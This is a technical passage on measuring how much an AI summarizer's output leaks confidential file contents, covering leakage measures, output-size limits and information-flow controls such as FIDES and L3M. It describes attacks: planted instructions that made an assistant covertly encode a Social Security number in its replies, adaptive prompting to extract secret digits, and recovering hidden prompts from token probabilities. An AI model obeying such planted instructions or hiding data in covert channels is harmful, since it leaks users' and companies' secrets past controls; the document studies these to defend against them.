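The widest definition is the safest. Any field or yes/no fact f is something a person could work out from the file x, so by the data-processing inequality the summary cannot leak more about f than about x. But the figure for a whole document is seldom small, because it counts every harmless detail that affects the wording. A narrower secret gives a more useful figure and needs more information to calculate:

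p(y|f) = Σ_x p(x|f) p(y|x).

The language model supplies p(y|x), the probability of a summary given a complete file, but the analyst has to estimate p(x|f), which describes how files with planned layoffs differ from files without them. Editing only the sentence about layoffs in one file misses the severance budget, the note about union talks and anything else that tends to accompany layoffs. An archive of past files, or a set of realistic complete variants, gives a better estimate.

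### What the reader already knows

Background knowledge changes the reader's prior, which may also be wrong. In *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* (Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, 2010), the reader guesses the secret they believe is most likely, and the analyst uses the true probabilities to calculate how often that guess is right.

In one published example, the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, and a program reveals whether it is in the lower or the upper pair. The reader also has a tip about whether the number is odd or even. If the tip is right 98% of the time, the program raises the reader's chance of guessing correctly from 49% to 98%. If the tip is right only 10% of the time, the chance rises from 5% to 10%. The program leaks 1 bit in both cases, but the reader is far more likely to guess the secret in the first.

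A company can't rely on misinformed readers to protect a secret, even if it plants the false rumour itself, as another program from Hamadou and colleagues shows. The program reveals the secret exactly when it is 0 or 3 but gives the same output for 1 and 2. A reader whose tip is always wrong has no chance of guessing the secret before the program runs and a 50% chance afterward, because in half the cases the output contradicts the tip and the reader drops it. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result, that if an output can make one reader certain of a fact, it can do the same for every reader who considers the same files possible, whatever their priors.

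The analyst should also assume that the reader knows how the summarizer behaves, because a reader can often experiment with the same commercial model and may not need the company's exact instructions. Fairoze and colleagues found that a decoder trained under one confidentiality instruction still worked under others.

### What the reader sees and who writes the prompt

Most readers see only the text, but some systems also return the probabilities from which the model drew each token. In the earlier example, where the model writes "staff" with probability 0.6 if the company plans layoffs and 0.4 if it does not, the word leaks 0.03 bits. A reader who can also see the probability learns whether the company plans layoffs, which is one full bit. A reader who sees both the text and the probabilities can never learn less than one who sees only the text.

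*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) reconstructs hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. Its method combines the probabilities from several generation steps, which it can compress without loss because a model's output vectors occupy a low-dimensional space. It recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate from 17% to 60%. A leakage figure for text alone is therefore a poor guide to leakage from a service that also returns token probabilities.

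The same goes for the model's reasoning, the working text that some models write before they answer, which may quote the file directly. Even a hidden reasoning trace can leak information about the file if the usage log shows the trace's length and the model reasons longer about files that mention layoffs. The summary's length adds nothing for someone who has the summary, but it matters if someone else can see only the size of the message. An observer may also see one output or many. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) contrasts a computer at the end of a shared processing chain, which receives a single output, with a user of a web service who can keep sending requests.

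That user also chooses the prompt, which greatly affects how much the summary can reveal. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) analyses systems in which one party holds the secret and the other supplies an input. The min-capacity of such a system equals its min-capacity under the most revealing input. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 prompts reveal nothing about the merger target and one makes the model name it. The average leakage over prompts is 0.006 bits, but a reader who can choose the prompt can get all 6 bits.

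Fairoze and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from this freedom. With Claude Opus 4.6, their success rate on four-digit numbers was 82% when they chose each prompt based on the digits already recovered, and 44% with fixed prompts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same approach did worse than fixed prompts, 23% against 44%. In a more aggressive test, they planted instructions that made a personal assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number in a feature of its output that they had chosen beforehand. With Opus, they recovered the first digit in 97.1% of trials, and the other eight in 76.5% of those. The assistant never revealed the number when they asked for it directly.

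The specification should also include the company's own part of the prompt. Fairoze and colleagues recovered about 5% of the digits from Opus with a one-line confidentiality instruction, below the 10% expected by chance, but 64% with a long confidentiality policy. The secret's position also matters. When Holtzman and West moved the secret word to the user's message from the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, the guesser's success with DeepSeek's stories rose from 78% to 94%.

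### Leakage beyond the permitted content

The reader of the merger file is supposed to learn the timetable, so low total leakage is the wrong goal. If there are 16 equally likely closing dates, a summary that gives only the correct date leaks 4 bits about the file. A summary that omits the date but reveals the layoffs leaks 1 bit. The second summary is safer if judged by total leakage, although it leaves out the date the reader needs and reveals a secret.

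Conditional mutual information leaves out the permitted part. Let Z be everything the reader already knows or is allowed to be told. Then

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

The first term is the uncertainty about the secret for someone who has Z, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after that person reads the summary. For a reader cleared only for the timetable, "the target is a regional bank" leaks 3 bits about the target. If the reader is also cleared to know the sector, both terms are 3 bits and the leakage is zero.

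Permitted content can itself reveal something about the secret. The total divides into two parts:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The first part is the responsibility of whoever decided what the reader may know. The buyer in the earlier example allows eight extra weeks for regulators if the price is above a billion. If a quarter of the 1,024 possible prices are above a billion and the reader can recognise the extra weeks, the timetable reveals 0.81 bits about the price before the model writes anything. Conditioning on the timetable excludes those bits from the leakage attributed to the model, but the reader still has them. A company should therefore calculate both parts.

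Issa and colleagues define conditional maximal leakage for cases where the reader's aim is unknown. For finite sets of secrets and outputs, it is

log₂ max_z Σ_y max_x p(y|x,z),

where x runs over the secrets that are still possible given z. The analyst calculates the min-capacity separately for each version of the permitted content and reports the largest result. Suppose the reader may know the sector, and the summary also names the target's home city, but only for regional banks, where the city is enough to identify the firm. Conditional mutual information is 3 bits one time in eight, or 0.375 bits on average. Conditional maximal leakage is 3 bits, which is the more relevant figure for anyone whose file concerns a regional bank. To score a single summary, Saeidian and colleagues define a conditional version of the pointwise measure, log₂ max_x p(x|y,z)/p(x|z). It gives 3 bits for a summary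 that names the city and 0 for the rest.

The analyst can bound leakage without listing all of the reader's background knowledge if that knowledge is related to the summary only through the secret. Issa and colleagues prove that, under this condition, conditional maximal leakage cannot exceed ordinary maximal leakage, so the ordinary figure is an upper bound. Permitted content usually breaks the condition, because the model reads the timetable and writes about it directly. The analyst can restore the condition by treating the whole file, including the timetable, as the secret. The resulting bound is valid but loose, because it includes all the bits that the summary is meant to convey.

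### When permitted and restricted content mix

The two kinds of content are easiest to separate in a record with fields. *Permit* (2026), which describes how to control what a model reveals at different permission levels, gives the example of a medical record. At the lowest level, the model makes only a generic statement. Higher levels add age, gender and symptoms, then the patient's name, and finally the ID number, telephone number and address. A reply counts as a leak if any string in it matches a field that the level does not permit.

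String matching is reasonable for ID numbers, but in a merger summary it would miss a description such as "a lender with branches along the river", and it could wrongly flag a 900-day timetable if the price were 900 million. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention its company's shortage of capital. Its report on an unrelated topic contains phrases such as "running out of money" and "sufficient capital". No single sentence states the secret, so an editor cannot fix the report by deleting one sentence.

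*QuanText* (2026), a study of how to share text without revealing secrets about the dataset as a whole, separates a text's content from its style (word choice, phrasing and length). Style can reveal a secret because it varies with the content. If no style is more than l times as likely with one content as with another, the style carries at most log₂ l bits of information about the content. If l is 2, for example, the limit is 1 bit. This limit is hard to use for a language model because a single phrase that can appear with only one content makes l infinite.

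To measure conditional leakage, the company has to separate permitted from restricted content in the file, but not in the summary. It can list the permitted content before the model runs. Anything in the summary that varies with the restricted facts beyond what the list accounts for then counts as leakage, including tone and emphasis. Conditional leakage is zero exactly when a writer who had only Z could have produced every possible summary with the same probabilities. A later section covers the reference model, which is used to calculate this.

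Deciding what belongs on the permitted list still takes judgment. Suppose 80% of files with planned layoffs and 20% of files without them describe the closing date as "subject to talks with the unions", and the summary repeats the phrase whenever it appears. If the list contains only dates, the phrase leaks 0.28 bits about the layoffs. If the list also includes the reasons for the dates, the conditional leakage is zero, but the permitted content now reveals the 0.28 bits. When colleagues disagree about what belongs on the list, the analyst can calculate the leakage both ways, and if the difference is small, the disagreement hardly matters.

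### Facts that are in no document

An employee who reads the merger summary may care most about whether their own office will close. The file never mentions this, but the summary may still help them work it out. In a well-known example from Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, discussed by Saeidian and colleagues (2023), someone who knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can learn her exact height from a table of national averages, even if the data behind it do not include her. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) uses the term collateral leakage for the same effect in programs, including programs that change the secret while they run.

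Suppose the office has a 60% chance of closing if the company plans layoffs and a 2% chance if it does not, which makes 31% overall. The summary's only clue is the choice between "staff" and "teams". An employee who reads "staff" should raise the probability of closure to 36.8%. Nobody can list every fact that might be correlated with a file in this way, and some correlations may be discovered only later.

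Alvim and colleagues proved in their 2014 paper that such a list is unnecessary. Leakage about any correlated fact, measured as a ratio, cannot exceed the min-capacity of the channel from file to summary. The name "Dalenius" bound refers to Tore Dalenius, whose goal for databases the first section described. The argument treats the situation as a cascade, meaning two channels in a row. The outside fact w makes some files more likely than others, and the file x makes some summaries more likely than others. The combined channel is

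p(y|w) = Σ_x p(x|w) p(y|x).

For each summary y, this is a weighted average of the entries in column y of the model's table, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The largest entry in each column of the combined table is therefore no larger than the largest entry in the same column of the model's table. Min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum of these column maxima, so the combined channel's min-capacity is no larger than the model's. By the Miracle Theorem, the combined channel's min-capacity limits leakage about w for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

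In the office example, the column maxima of the model's table are 0.6 for both "staff" and "teams", which gives a min-capacity of log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 bits. In the combined table, the column maxima are 0.594 for "staff", if the office will close, and 0.542 for "teams", if it will stay open. The min-capacity is therefore log₂ 1.136 = 0.18 bits.

Alvim and colleagues use a more general proof, which converts any gain function for the outside fact into one for the file by averaging the gain over the outside facts that could accompany each file. The employee worried about the office can then be treated as another reader of the file, with an unusual aim. The proof also works for additive leakage. They also prove a second limit: the summary cannot reveal more about the office than the file itself would. If the file contains almost no information about offices, this limit may be tighter than the first.

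Bordenabe and Smith prove in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow* that allowing arbitrary correlations is equivalent to allowing arbitrary gain functions. The bound is exact by the earlier shattering argument, so an analyst can get a smaller figure only by assuming something about the correlation.

The cascade argument requires that the outside fact affect the summary only through the file. If the model has also read an email about office closures, the fact can also affect the summary through the email, and the bound for the merger file does not cover that. The analyst then has to include the email, and anything else the model could draw on, in the secret.

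### A limit on the rise, not on the harm

The bound limits only the factor by which the reader's chance of guessing correctly can grow. Issa and colleagues point out that the summarizer's designer can control that factor but not the chance the reader starts with. With a maximal leakage of 1 bit, the chance can at most double, for example from 5% to 10% on one question and from 45% to 90% on another. If the reader starts at 60%, doubling would exceed 100%, so the bound sets no limit. The bound also doesn't measure how much damage a correct guess would do.

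Saeidian and colleagues (2023) suggest that a disclosure should count as a breach if it reveals facts that vary from case to case, but not if it reveals facts that someone who knew the general population could have predicted. On this view, an insurer that learns the rate of lung disease among smokers and raises Bob's premium has not violated Bob's privacy, because the rate describes smokers in general. Saeidian and colleagues also prove that if every output leaks at most ε bits on the pointwise measure, no reader can become certain of a fact when the best guess beforehand had a probability below 2^−ε of being right.

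This rule suits large secrets better than small ones. A limit of 3 bits would stop any summary from fully revealing the merger target, since the best prior guess has a probability of only 1/64. The same limit would let a summary reveal the layoffs completely, because that takes only 1 bit. It would also let a reader become nearly certain of a fact whose prior probability was just below 1/8. For a sensitive yes/no fact, the company needs a much lower limit and an estimate of the highest prior any reader might plausibly have.

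### A specification for the merger file

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret (X) | Target, price and layoffs together (17 bits), with a separate figure for each |
| Permitted content (Z) | A written list of dates, without reasons and without the sector |
| Revealed by the permitted content | 0.81 bits about the price, through the regulators' extra weeks |
| Background knowledge | Public news, the buyer's habits, the model, its instructions and the usual form of merger files |
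| Prior | Uniform, then a second calculation with half the probability on one firm |
| Output (Y) | The text of one summary of up to 200 tokens, with no token probabilities, reasoning, usage log or timing |
| Prompt | Fixed by the company, with no text from the reader in the prompt or the file |
| Model | One named version at temperature 1 |
| Outside facts | Closure of the reader's office, 31% likely before the summary |
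| Measures | Conditional mutual information and conditional maximal leakage |

Suppose the model always names the sector, repeats the phrase about union talks whenever the file contains it, and reveals nothing else beyond the dates. With the uniform prior, the summaries' conditional mutual information is 3.28 bits, with 3 bits about the target and 0.28 about the layoffs. Their conditional maximal leakage is log₂(8 × 1.6), or 3.68 bits. If the company adds the sector to the permitted list, the figures fall to 0.28 and 0.68 bits, although the summaries stay the same.

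## Bounding leakage by limiting the output

A summarizer that can only produce one of eight fixed texts can reveal at most 3 bits, whatever the file contains and however the model behaves. Issa and colleagues prove that, in general, leakage cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. This bound follows from the formula for min-capacity, which adds up the largest probability in each column of the channel table. No probability is larger than 1, so the sum cannot be larger than the number of columns. Mutual information never exceeds min-capacity, so the same bound applies to it. An analyst can calculate the bound without running the model or knowing the reader's prior or aim.

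For free text, the bound is very large. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry up to log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits, so a summary of 200 tokens can carry about 3,520 bits. That vocabulary size is realistic. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) lists 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 248,000 for Qwen3.5. But leakage also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible secrets, which is only 17 bits for the merger secret. The output bound is about 200 times that, so it is useless here. Even a single token could convey the target, the price and the layoffs if the model and the reader share a code that assigns a token to each combination.

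Counting output bits works better when the secret is very large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses limiting the data that leaves a data centre to defend against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If only 10 gigabytes leave the building, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes of weights, whatever the method. With a merger file, the secret is small compared with the output.

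### The entropy of English

Almost all sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish that no model would write as a summary, so counting them all is far too generous. Mutual information can also be written

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

which means that it cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of the summaries themselves.

Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. Lufkin and colleagues recount that the guessers' uncertainty fell as they saw more of the text, up to about 100 letters, and that Shannon put the long-run entropy at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter.

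Researchers now use language models for the same game. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8, a compression program that uses the model needs 3 bits to record that token. The average number of bits per token over a large body of text, known as the code length, is an upper bound on the true entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, calculated it for four models. Their results agree with Shannon's range at 100 characters of context, but the code length was still falling at 10,000 characters. Lufkin and colleagues also found that each of twelve doublings of the context lowered the code length in books and scientific papers.

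English has no single entropy that an analyst could look up, because each new character adds less information when the reader already has more related text. This helps the analyst a little, since a reader who has the permitted timetable and last month's summary could predict much of this month's.

In Scheibner and colleagues' data, story summaries average about 4.5 characters per token, so 200 tokens are about 900 characters. Published compression results give a rough idea of the limit for a text of that length. According to *StateSMix* (2026), the strongest compressors without a large pretrained model need 1.17 to 1.27 bits per character on Wikipedia text. *Llamazip* (2025) cites 0.84 bits per character for LLMZip, an earlier system that used a language model, on a document that was probably not in the model's training data. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot conversation logs using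 the language model Mistral 7B. They needed 18% of the bits that counting tokens would give, and 9% after adapting the model to each conversation's topic.

| Basis | Bits for 200 tokens | Multiple of the 17-bit secret |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of tokens | 3,520 | 207 |
| Compressor without a large pretrained model (1.17 bits per character) | 1,050 | 62 |
| Shannon's estimate | 540 to 900 | 32 to 53 |
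| LLMZip | 760 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 630 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B adapted to the topic | 320 | 19 |

The last two rows are approximate because the percentages refer to Mistral's own tokens, but no plausible correction would bring them near 17 bits. Even at 9%, the limit is below 17 bits only for summaries of ten tokens or fewer.

The right figure for a merger summary could be higher or lower than these. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that text written by language models compresses better than human text and becomes more compressible as it gets longer. But when Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the rewrites were about a quarter of the length but still took about half as many bits. Each character carried roughly twice as many bits because the rewriting had removed the predictable phrases. A good summary is closer to these rewrites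 than to ordinary chat.

The main problem is that H(Y) includes every unpredictable choice of words, even choices unrelated to the secret, and better compression would not fix this. If a model summarizes the same file twice and writes "the parties expect to close in May" once and "closing should follow in May" the other time, the difference adds to the entropy of the text but reveals nothing about layoffs. The analyst would have to subtract H(Y|X), the entropy due to sampling, and computing it requires the model's probabilities.

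Entropy also limits only the average leakage. In the earlier example, the model that occasionally copies out all three secret facts produces summaries with an entropy of 0.028 bits, but its min-capacity is 7.0 bits. A company therefore cannot use the compressibility of typical summaries to bound the reader's chance of guessing correctly.

### Temperature zero

At temperature 0, each file X has only one summary Y, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the summary, H(Y). The summary is more predictable to someone who has the file, but the reader does not have it.

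At temperature 0, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of outputs that can occur, as with Smith's two programs. If only the secret in the merger file varies, there are at most 131,072 possible summaries, so the bound falls from 3,520 bits to 17. But 17 bits is the whole secret, and the leakage reaches 17 bits if each version of the file produces a different summary, however slight the differences.

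Temperature 0 helps only if many versions of the file share a summary. If the 131,072 versions produced 1,000 different summaries, the min-capacity would be about 10 bits. To establish this, the company would have to run the model on every version, which is possible for three facts with known lists of values but not for a real document full of free text. Testing a sample would not be enough, because an untested version might produce a new summary. Hosted services also vary slightly between runs at temperature 0, which would add further outputs.

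A more reliable method is to write the 1,000 summaries in advance and let the model choose one. The 10-bit limit then holds at any temperature, and nobody has to test the model to confirm it.

### Yes/no answers, lists, forms and menus

A yes/no answer can leak at most 1 bit, and a choice from a list of N options can leak at most log₂ N bits. The limit for a form is the sum of the limits for its fields. If the model may include or leave out each of ten pre-approved sentences, there are 2¹⁰ possible summaries and the limit is 10 bits.

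These limits hold even if an attacker controls the model. In the test described earlier, planted instructions made an assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number, or 29.9 bits, in its replies. A single choice from a ten-bit menu could raise an attacker's chance of guessing a random nine-digit number from one in a billion to at most about one in a million.

The analyst has to count everything the reader can observe. If the model can also choose the order of the ten sentences, the number of possible summaries rises from 1,024 to 9,864,101. This raises the limit to 23.2 bits, which is more than the merger secret contains. A blank field or an error message also counts as a possible output. If the reader can tell in which minute of an hour the summary arrived, and the model can influence that, the delivery time can add as much as 5.9 bits. Ordinary software should therefore put the model's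 choices into a fixed template and send the result at a fixed time.

The limit still applies to the average over outputs, so a single output can reveal more. If the model answers yes or no to whether the target, price and layoffs match a particular combination, a "yes" is rare but reveals all 17 bits.

### Capacity in security policies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that considers an output's capacity when deciding where data may go. FIDES controls AI agents that read messages and use tools such as email and calendars. Each piece of data has a label showing who may read it and whether its source is trusted, and FIDES checks these labels before the agent uses a tool.

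The labels also record the type of the data. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no value to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then treat data from the same source differently depending on its type. For example, it can accept a yes/no value derived from an untrusted email but reject a sentence derived from the same email.

Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. An isolated model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces this format by blocking, at each step, any token that would break it. The agent sees only the answer. If it is "yes", the isolated model extracts the date and the names into a variable, and the agent passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker who wrote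 one of the emails can thus affect the agent's decision by at most 1 bit.

In this example the limit protects the agent from the emails, but the same calculation can also bound how much a reader learns about a secret. A company could let someone without clearance receive a yes/no answer about the merger file and block any free text. With FIDES, whoever writes the policy still has to decide whether leaking 1 bit is acceptable, and for the layoffs it would not be. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove also doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools or from timing. For example, someone who sees a new event in the calendar knows what the isolated model answered.

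*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running groups of agents and measures its channels in bits. In one example, a private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, while a researcher agent can search the web but cannot read the code. The private agent sends the researcher questions by internal mail. If each exchange uses one message padded to k bytes, everything the researcher sends out reveals at most 8k bits about the code. A 50-byte message therefore limits the leak to 400 bits, however many searches the researcher makes. The padding is necessary because a message's length can also carry information. The number and timing of messages, and any file both agents can see, can carry information too, so the analyst must count these channels or rule them out.

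In another example, an isolated model reads a bug report from the public and answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a fixed question. The software converts failures, timeouts and any other reply to "unclear", so only three outputs are possible. Leakage is therefore at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per report, provided that timing reveals nothing more.

Eisenach and colleagues also propose a budget for the information that messages could contain. Each message would count against the budget by its length after lossless compression, which shrinks a text so that the original can be recovered exactly. Stock phrases would then use little of the budget, and unexpected content would use more. A choice among N options would use at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for a menu of up to 256, no matter how much the sender had read before choosing. This applies only if the recipient already has the menu. If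 the sender writes the options after reading the secret, the text of the options counts as well. They have not implemented this part of L3M, so the current version enforces no such budget.

The compressed length bounds leakage on average, because the average code length cannot be lower than the entropy, but it does not limit what a particular message reveals. The "yes" that confirms all three merger facts compresses to 1 bit and reveals 17. To bound min-capacity, a company could instead replace every message whose compressed length exceeds k bits with a fixed notice. If no compressed message is the beginning of another, at most 2ᵏ messages can pass, so the min-capacity is at most log₂(2ᵏ + 1). This would be very restrictive for free text. At the best rate in the table above, a 10-bit limit allows about six tokens.

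### A ten-bit form for the merger file

Suppose the company replaces the 200-token summary with a form that has five fields and four options in each:

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Closing quarter | First, second, third, fourth |
| Part of the quarter | Opening weeks, before the middle, after the middle, final weeks |
| Regulators' review | Not started, under way, cleared, contested |
| Reason for the latest change of date | No change, regulators, financing, other |
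| Next step | Filing, shareholder vote, signing, other |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to fill in the form, so it can leak at most 10 bits, whatever the options mean. None of the options mentions the target, the price or the layoffs, but a model could still use the fields as a code. It could convey the exact price, or it could convey the target, the layoffs and which eighth of the price range the price falls in.

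A reader's chance of guessing correctly can rise by a factor of up to 1,024. For the whole secret, it rises from 2⁻¹⁷ to at most 2⁻⁷, or from 1 in 131,072 to 1 in 128. The bound sets no limit on questions where the reader's chance already starts at 1 in 1,024 or better:

| What the reader wants to know | Chance before | Limit after a 10-bit form | Limit after a yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, price and layoffs | 1 in 131,072 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 65,536 |
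| Target and price | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32,768 |
| Price | 1 in 1,024 | None | 1 in 512 |
| Target | 1 in 64 | None | 1 in 32 |
| Layoffs | 1 in 2 | None | None |

Limiting the form's size does not protect the fact about layoffs, because it is a single bit and even a yes/no answer can reveal it. The limit for the whole secret depends on what the reader already believes. A reader who already assigns one firm a probability of one half starts with a 1 in 4,096 chance of naming all three facts, and the form can raise that chance to at most 1 in 4.

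Part of the 10 bits is content the reader is supposed to have. If the permitted content includes the closing date, and ordinary software copies the date from the file into the first two fields, the model controls only the other three. Given the date, those three fields have 64 possible settings, so the conditional maximal leakage is at most 6 bits. That limit still doesn't keep the layoffs secret. To do that, the company has to control what the fields can depend on, for instance by having software fill in every field from the permitted list, or by removing everything related to layoffs before the model reads the file.

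Honest answers can also leak information. If the fourth field had an option for talks with the unions, it could reveal the same 0.28 bits about the layoffs as the phrase in the earlier example. This is far below the form's limit of 10 bits, but may still be more than the company wants to reveal.

### What the reader loses

A form can report only what its designer expected. If the closing depends on a court case in another country, the reader sees "other" and has to ask someone with clearance. Adding a comment box would solve this, but the leakage bound would again be the one for free text. The form also leaves out explanations and degrees of confidence, unless the designer allots bits to them.

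Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a few bits can help. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted a problem and then asked ten yes/no questions about its own solution. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered them while seeing the correct solution, and Haiku revised its work. On the easier problem sets, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first, compared with 7% to 38% on the harder sets.

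Much of the improvement came from the checking itself, though. On grade-school mathematics, Haiku corrected 23% of those problems when Opus answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set, the rates were 7.9% and 6.5%. The rate rose to 13.1% when Opus also wrote the questions. Ten bits seem to help more when someone who understands the problem chooses the questions, which suggests that people who know the reader's work should design the form. Rinberg and colleagues did not test summaries, and they expect quite different results for open-ended writing.

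It is also uncertain how much limiting outputs would reduce agents' usefulness. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated office tasks, where its policies stopped every attack that would have violated them. Without attacks, FIDES completed 59% of the tasks involving email, calendars and files, compared with 75% for an unprotected agent. In a workplace chat system, it completed 48%, compared with 93% for the unprotected agent. But the version they tested did not use constrained decoding, so these losses come from hiding data and blocking actions, and are little evidence of how much usefulness would be lost by using small typed outputs.

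The company can restore some readability without increasing the leakage by having a second model, which has had no access to the file, turn the completed form into a paragraph. By the data-processing inequality, the paragraph cannot reveal more about the file than the form does, even if it is 200 tokens long. Rinberg and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for data centres, in which the most capable model sends out only yes/no answers and a weaker one writes the text. The second model may invent details, so the reader should receive the form as well.

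A small output is worth the lost detail when the secret is hard to guess and the reader's questions are predictable. If a file contains a random ten-digit account number, a ten-bit form limits the chance of guessing it to about one in ten million, and such a form may be enough for a progress report on a routine transaction. The limit is even more useful if outsiders can put text into the file, because it does not depend on the model following its instructions. However, the company must keep track of how many forms it releases, since two ten-bit forms about the same merger can carry 20 bits in total, enough for the entire secret.

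## Bounding leakage from the model's own probabilities

Bounds based on the size of the output also count wording that has nothing to do with the secret. Access to the model's probabilities allows a tighter bound, because these probabilities show how much the file affected each choice of word.

### Replacing the average over all files

Mutual information is the average of

log₂ (p(y|x) / p(y)).

The company can compute the numerator by multiplying the model's token probabilities. The denominator is harder to compute because p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) is an average over every file the reader considers possible. For the merger secret, computing this average for one summary takes 131,072 runs of the model, and for free text it is impossible.

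The way round this is to replace p(y) with any fixed distribution r(y) that is easy to compute. The new ratio splits into two factors:

p(y|x)/r(y) = p(y|x)/p(y) × p(y)/r(y).

Taking logarithms and averaging gives

average of log₂ (p(y|x)/r(y)) = I(X;Y) + Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/r(y)).

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly r predicts the summaries and is never negative. The average log-ratio is therefore an upper bound on mutual information for any r, and a poor r only loosens the bound. In the "staff" example, the word has probability 0.6 with layoffs and 0.4 without, and it leaks 0.03 bits. If r gives "staff" a probability of 0.5, the bound is also 0.03 bits, but if r gives it 0.3, the bound rises to 0.15 bits.

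### The reference model

A good r predicts the summaries well without using the secret. The natural choice is the reference model, which is the same language model with the same instructions and the permitted content, but without the restricted content. Because both probabilities then take the permitted content Z as given, the result bounds conditional leakage:

I(X;Y|Z) ≤ average of log₂ (p(y|x,z)/r(y|z)).

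The four-firm channel, whose mutual information is 0.98 bits, shows how much depends on the reference.

| Reference's probabilities for "bank", "insurer", "neutral" | Average log-ratio | Largest log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 (the true averages) | 0.98 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | 1.03 bits | 1.38 bits |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 2.11 bits | 4.00 bits |

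In the last row, the bound exceeds the 2 bits that the secret contains. This is a realistic danger because a model that finds no target in its file will probably write something neutral, so it predicts the real summaries badly.

The company can give the reference model a decoy with an invented target, price and layoffs decision instead of leaving a gap in the file. It can also average the probabilities from several decoys. Averaging over K decoys gives a log-ratio at most log₂ K bits higher than using the best-predicting decoy alone, so with 16 decoys the difference is at most 4 bits. The company must choose the decoys without looking at the restricted content, because if the real file is always one of the 16, the log-ratio can never exceed 4 bits, even for a summary that copies the whole file.

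The leakage figure is also too small when the reference's file still contains information related to the secret. Suppose an editor prepares that file by deleting the sentence about layoffs but misses the note about union talks. Both versions of the model may then write "subject to talks with the unions", and the log-ratio for that phrase will be close to zero even though the phrase reveals 0.28 bits about the layoffs.

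If the permitted list contains everything the reader needs, the company could release the reference model's summary, which has no conditional leakage. The bound is useful when that summary isn't good enough, for example because the permitted facts are scattered through the file and nobody has extracted them all.

### The largest log-ratio

An average log-ratio says little about a single guess. For that, the company needs the largest log-ratio over all files and summaries. Suppose that p(y|x) is never more than 2ᵏ times r(y). Then the largest entry in column y of the channel table is at most 2ᵏ r(y). Since the probabilities r(y) add up to 1, the sum of the column maxima is at most 2ᵏ, and so

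min-capacity ≤ max log₂ (p(y|x)/r(y)), with the maximum over x and y.

Issa and colleagues show that the best possible r makes this an equality. That r is proportional to the column maxima. The second row of the table uses it, and the largest log-ratio there equals the channel's min-capacity of 1.38 bits. The true averages are the best reference for mutual information, but they aren't the best for min-capacity because they make the rare "insurer" summaries look more revealing.

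The difference between the two kinds of limit is large. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, derive a limit on guessing from an average log-ratio of at most β. If the secret is uniform, g is the chance of guessing it beforehand and s is the chance afterward, then

s log₂ (s/g) + (1 − s) log₂ ((1 − s)/(1 − g)) ≤ β.

If average leakage is limited to 10 bits, the reader's chance of guessing the whole 17-bit merger secret can still rise to 64%. Limiting the largest log-ratio to 10 bits instead keeps that chance to at most 1 in 128, the same as the ten-bit form. The average limit is much weaker because a model can meet it while revealing everything more than half the time and almost nothing otherwise.

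### Working token by token

A language model's probability for a summary is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum:

log₂ (p(y|x)/r(y)) = Σ log₂ (p(yₜ|x,y₁,…,yₜ₋₁) / r(yₜ|y₁,…,yₜ₋₁)).

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token given the same preceding text. Suppose the average log-ratio is 0.05 bits on 190 of a summary's 200 tokens and 4 bits on the other ten. The total is 190 × 0.05 + 10 × 4 = 49.5 bits. This is far below the 320 bits from the best compression estimate, but it still can't rule out that the summary reveals all of a 17-bit secret. The calculation does help locate possible leakage, since ten tokens account for 40 of the 49.5 bits.

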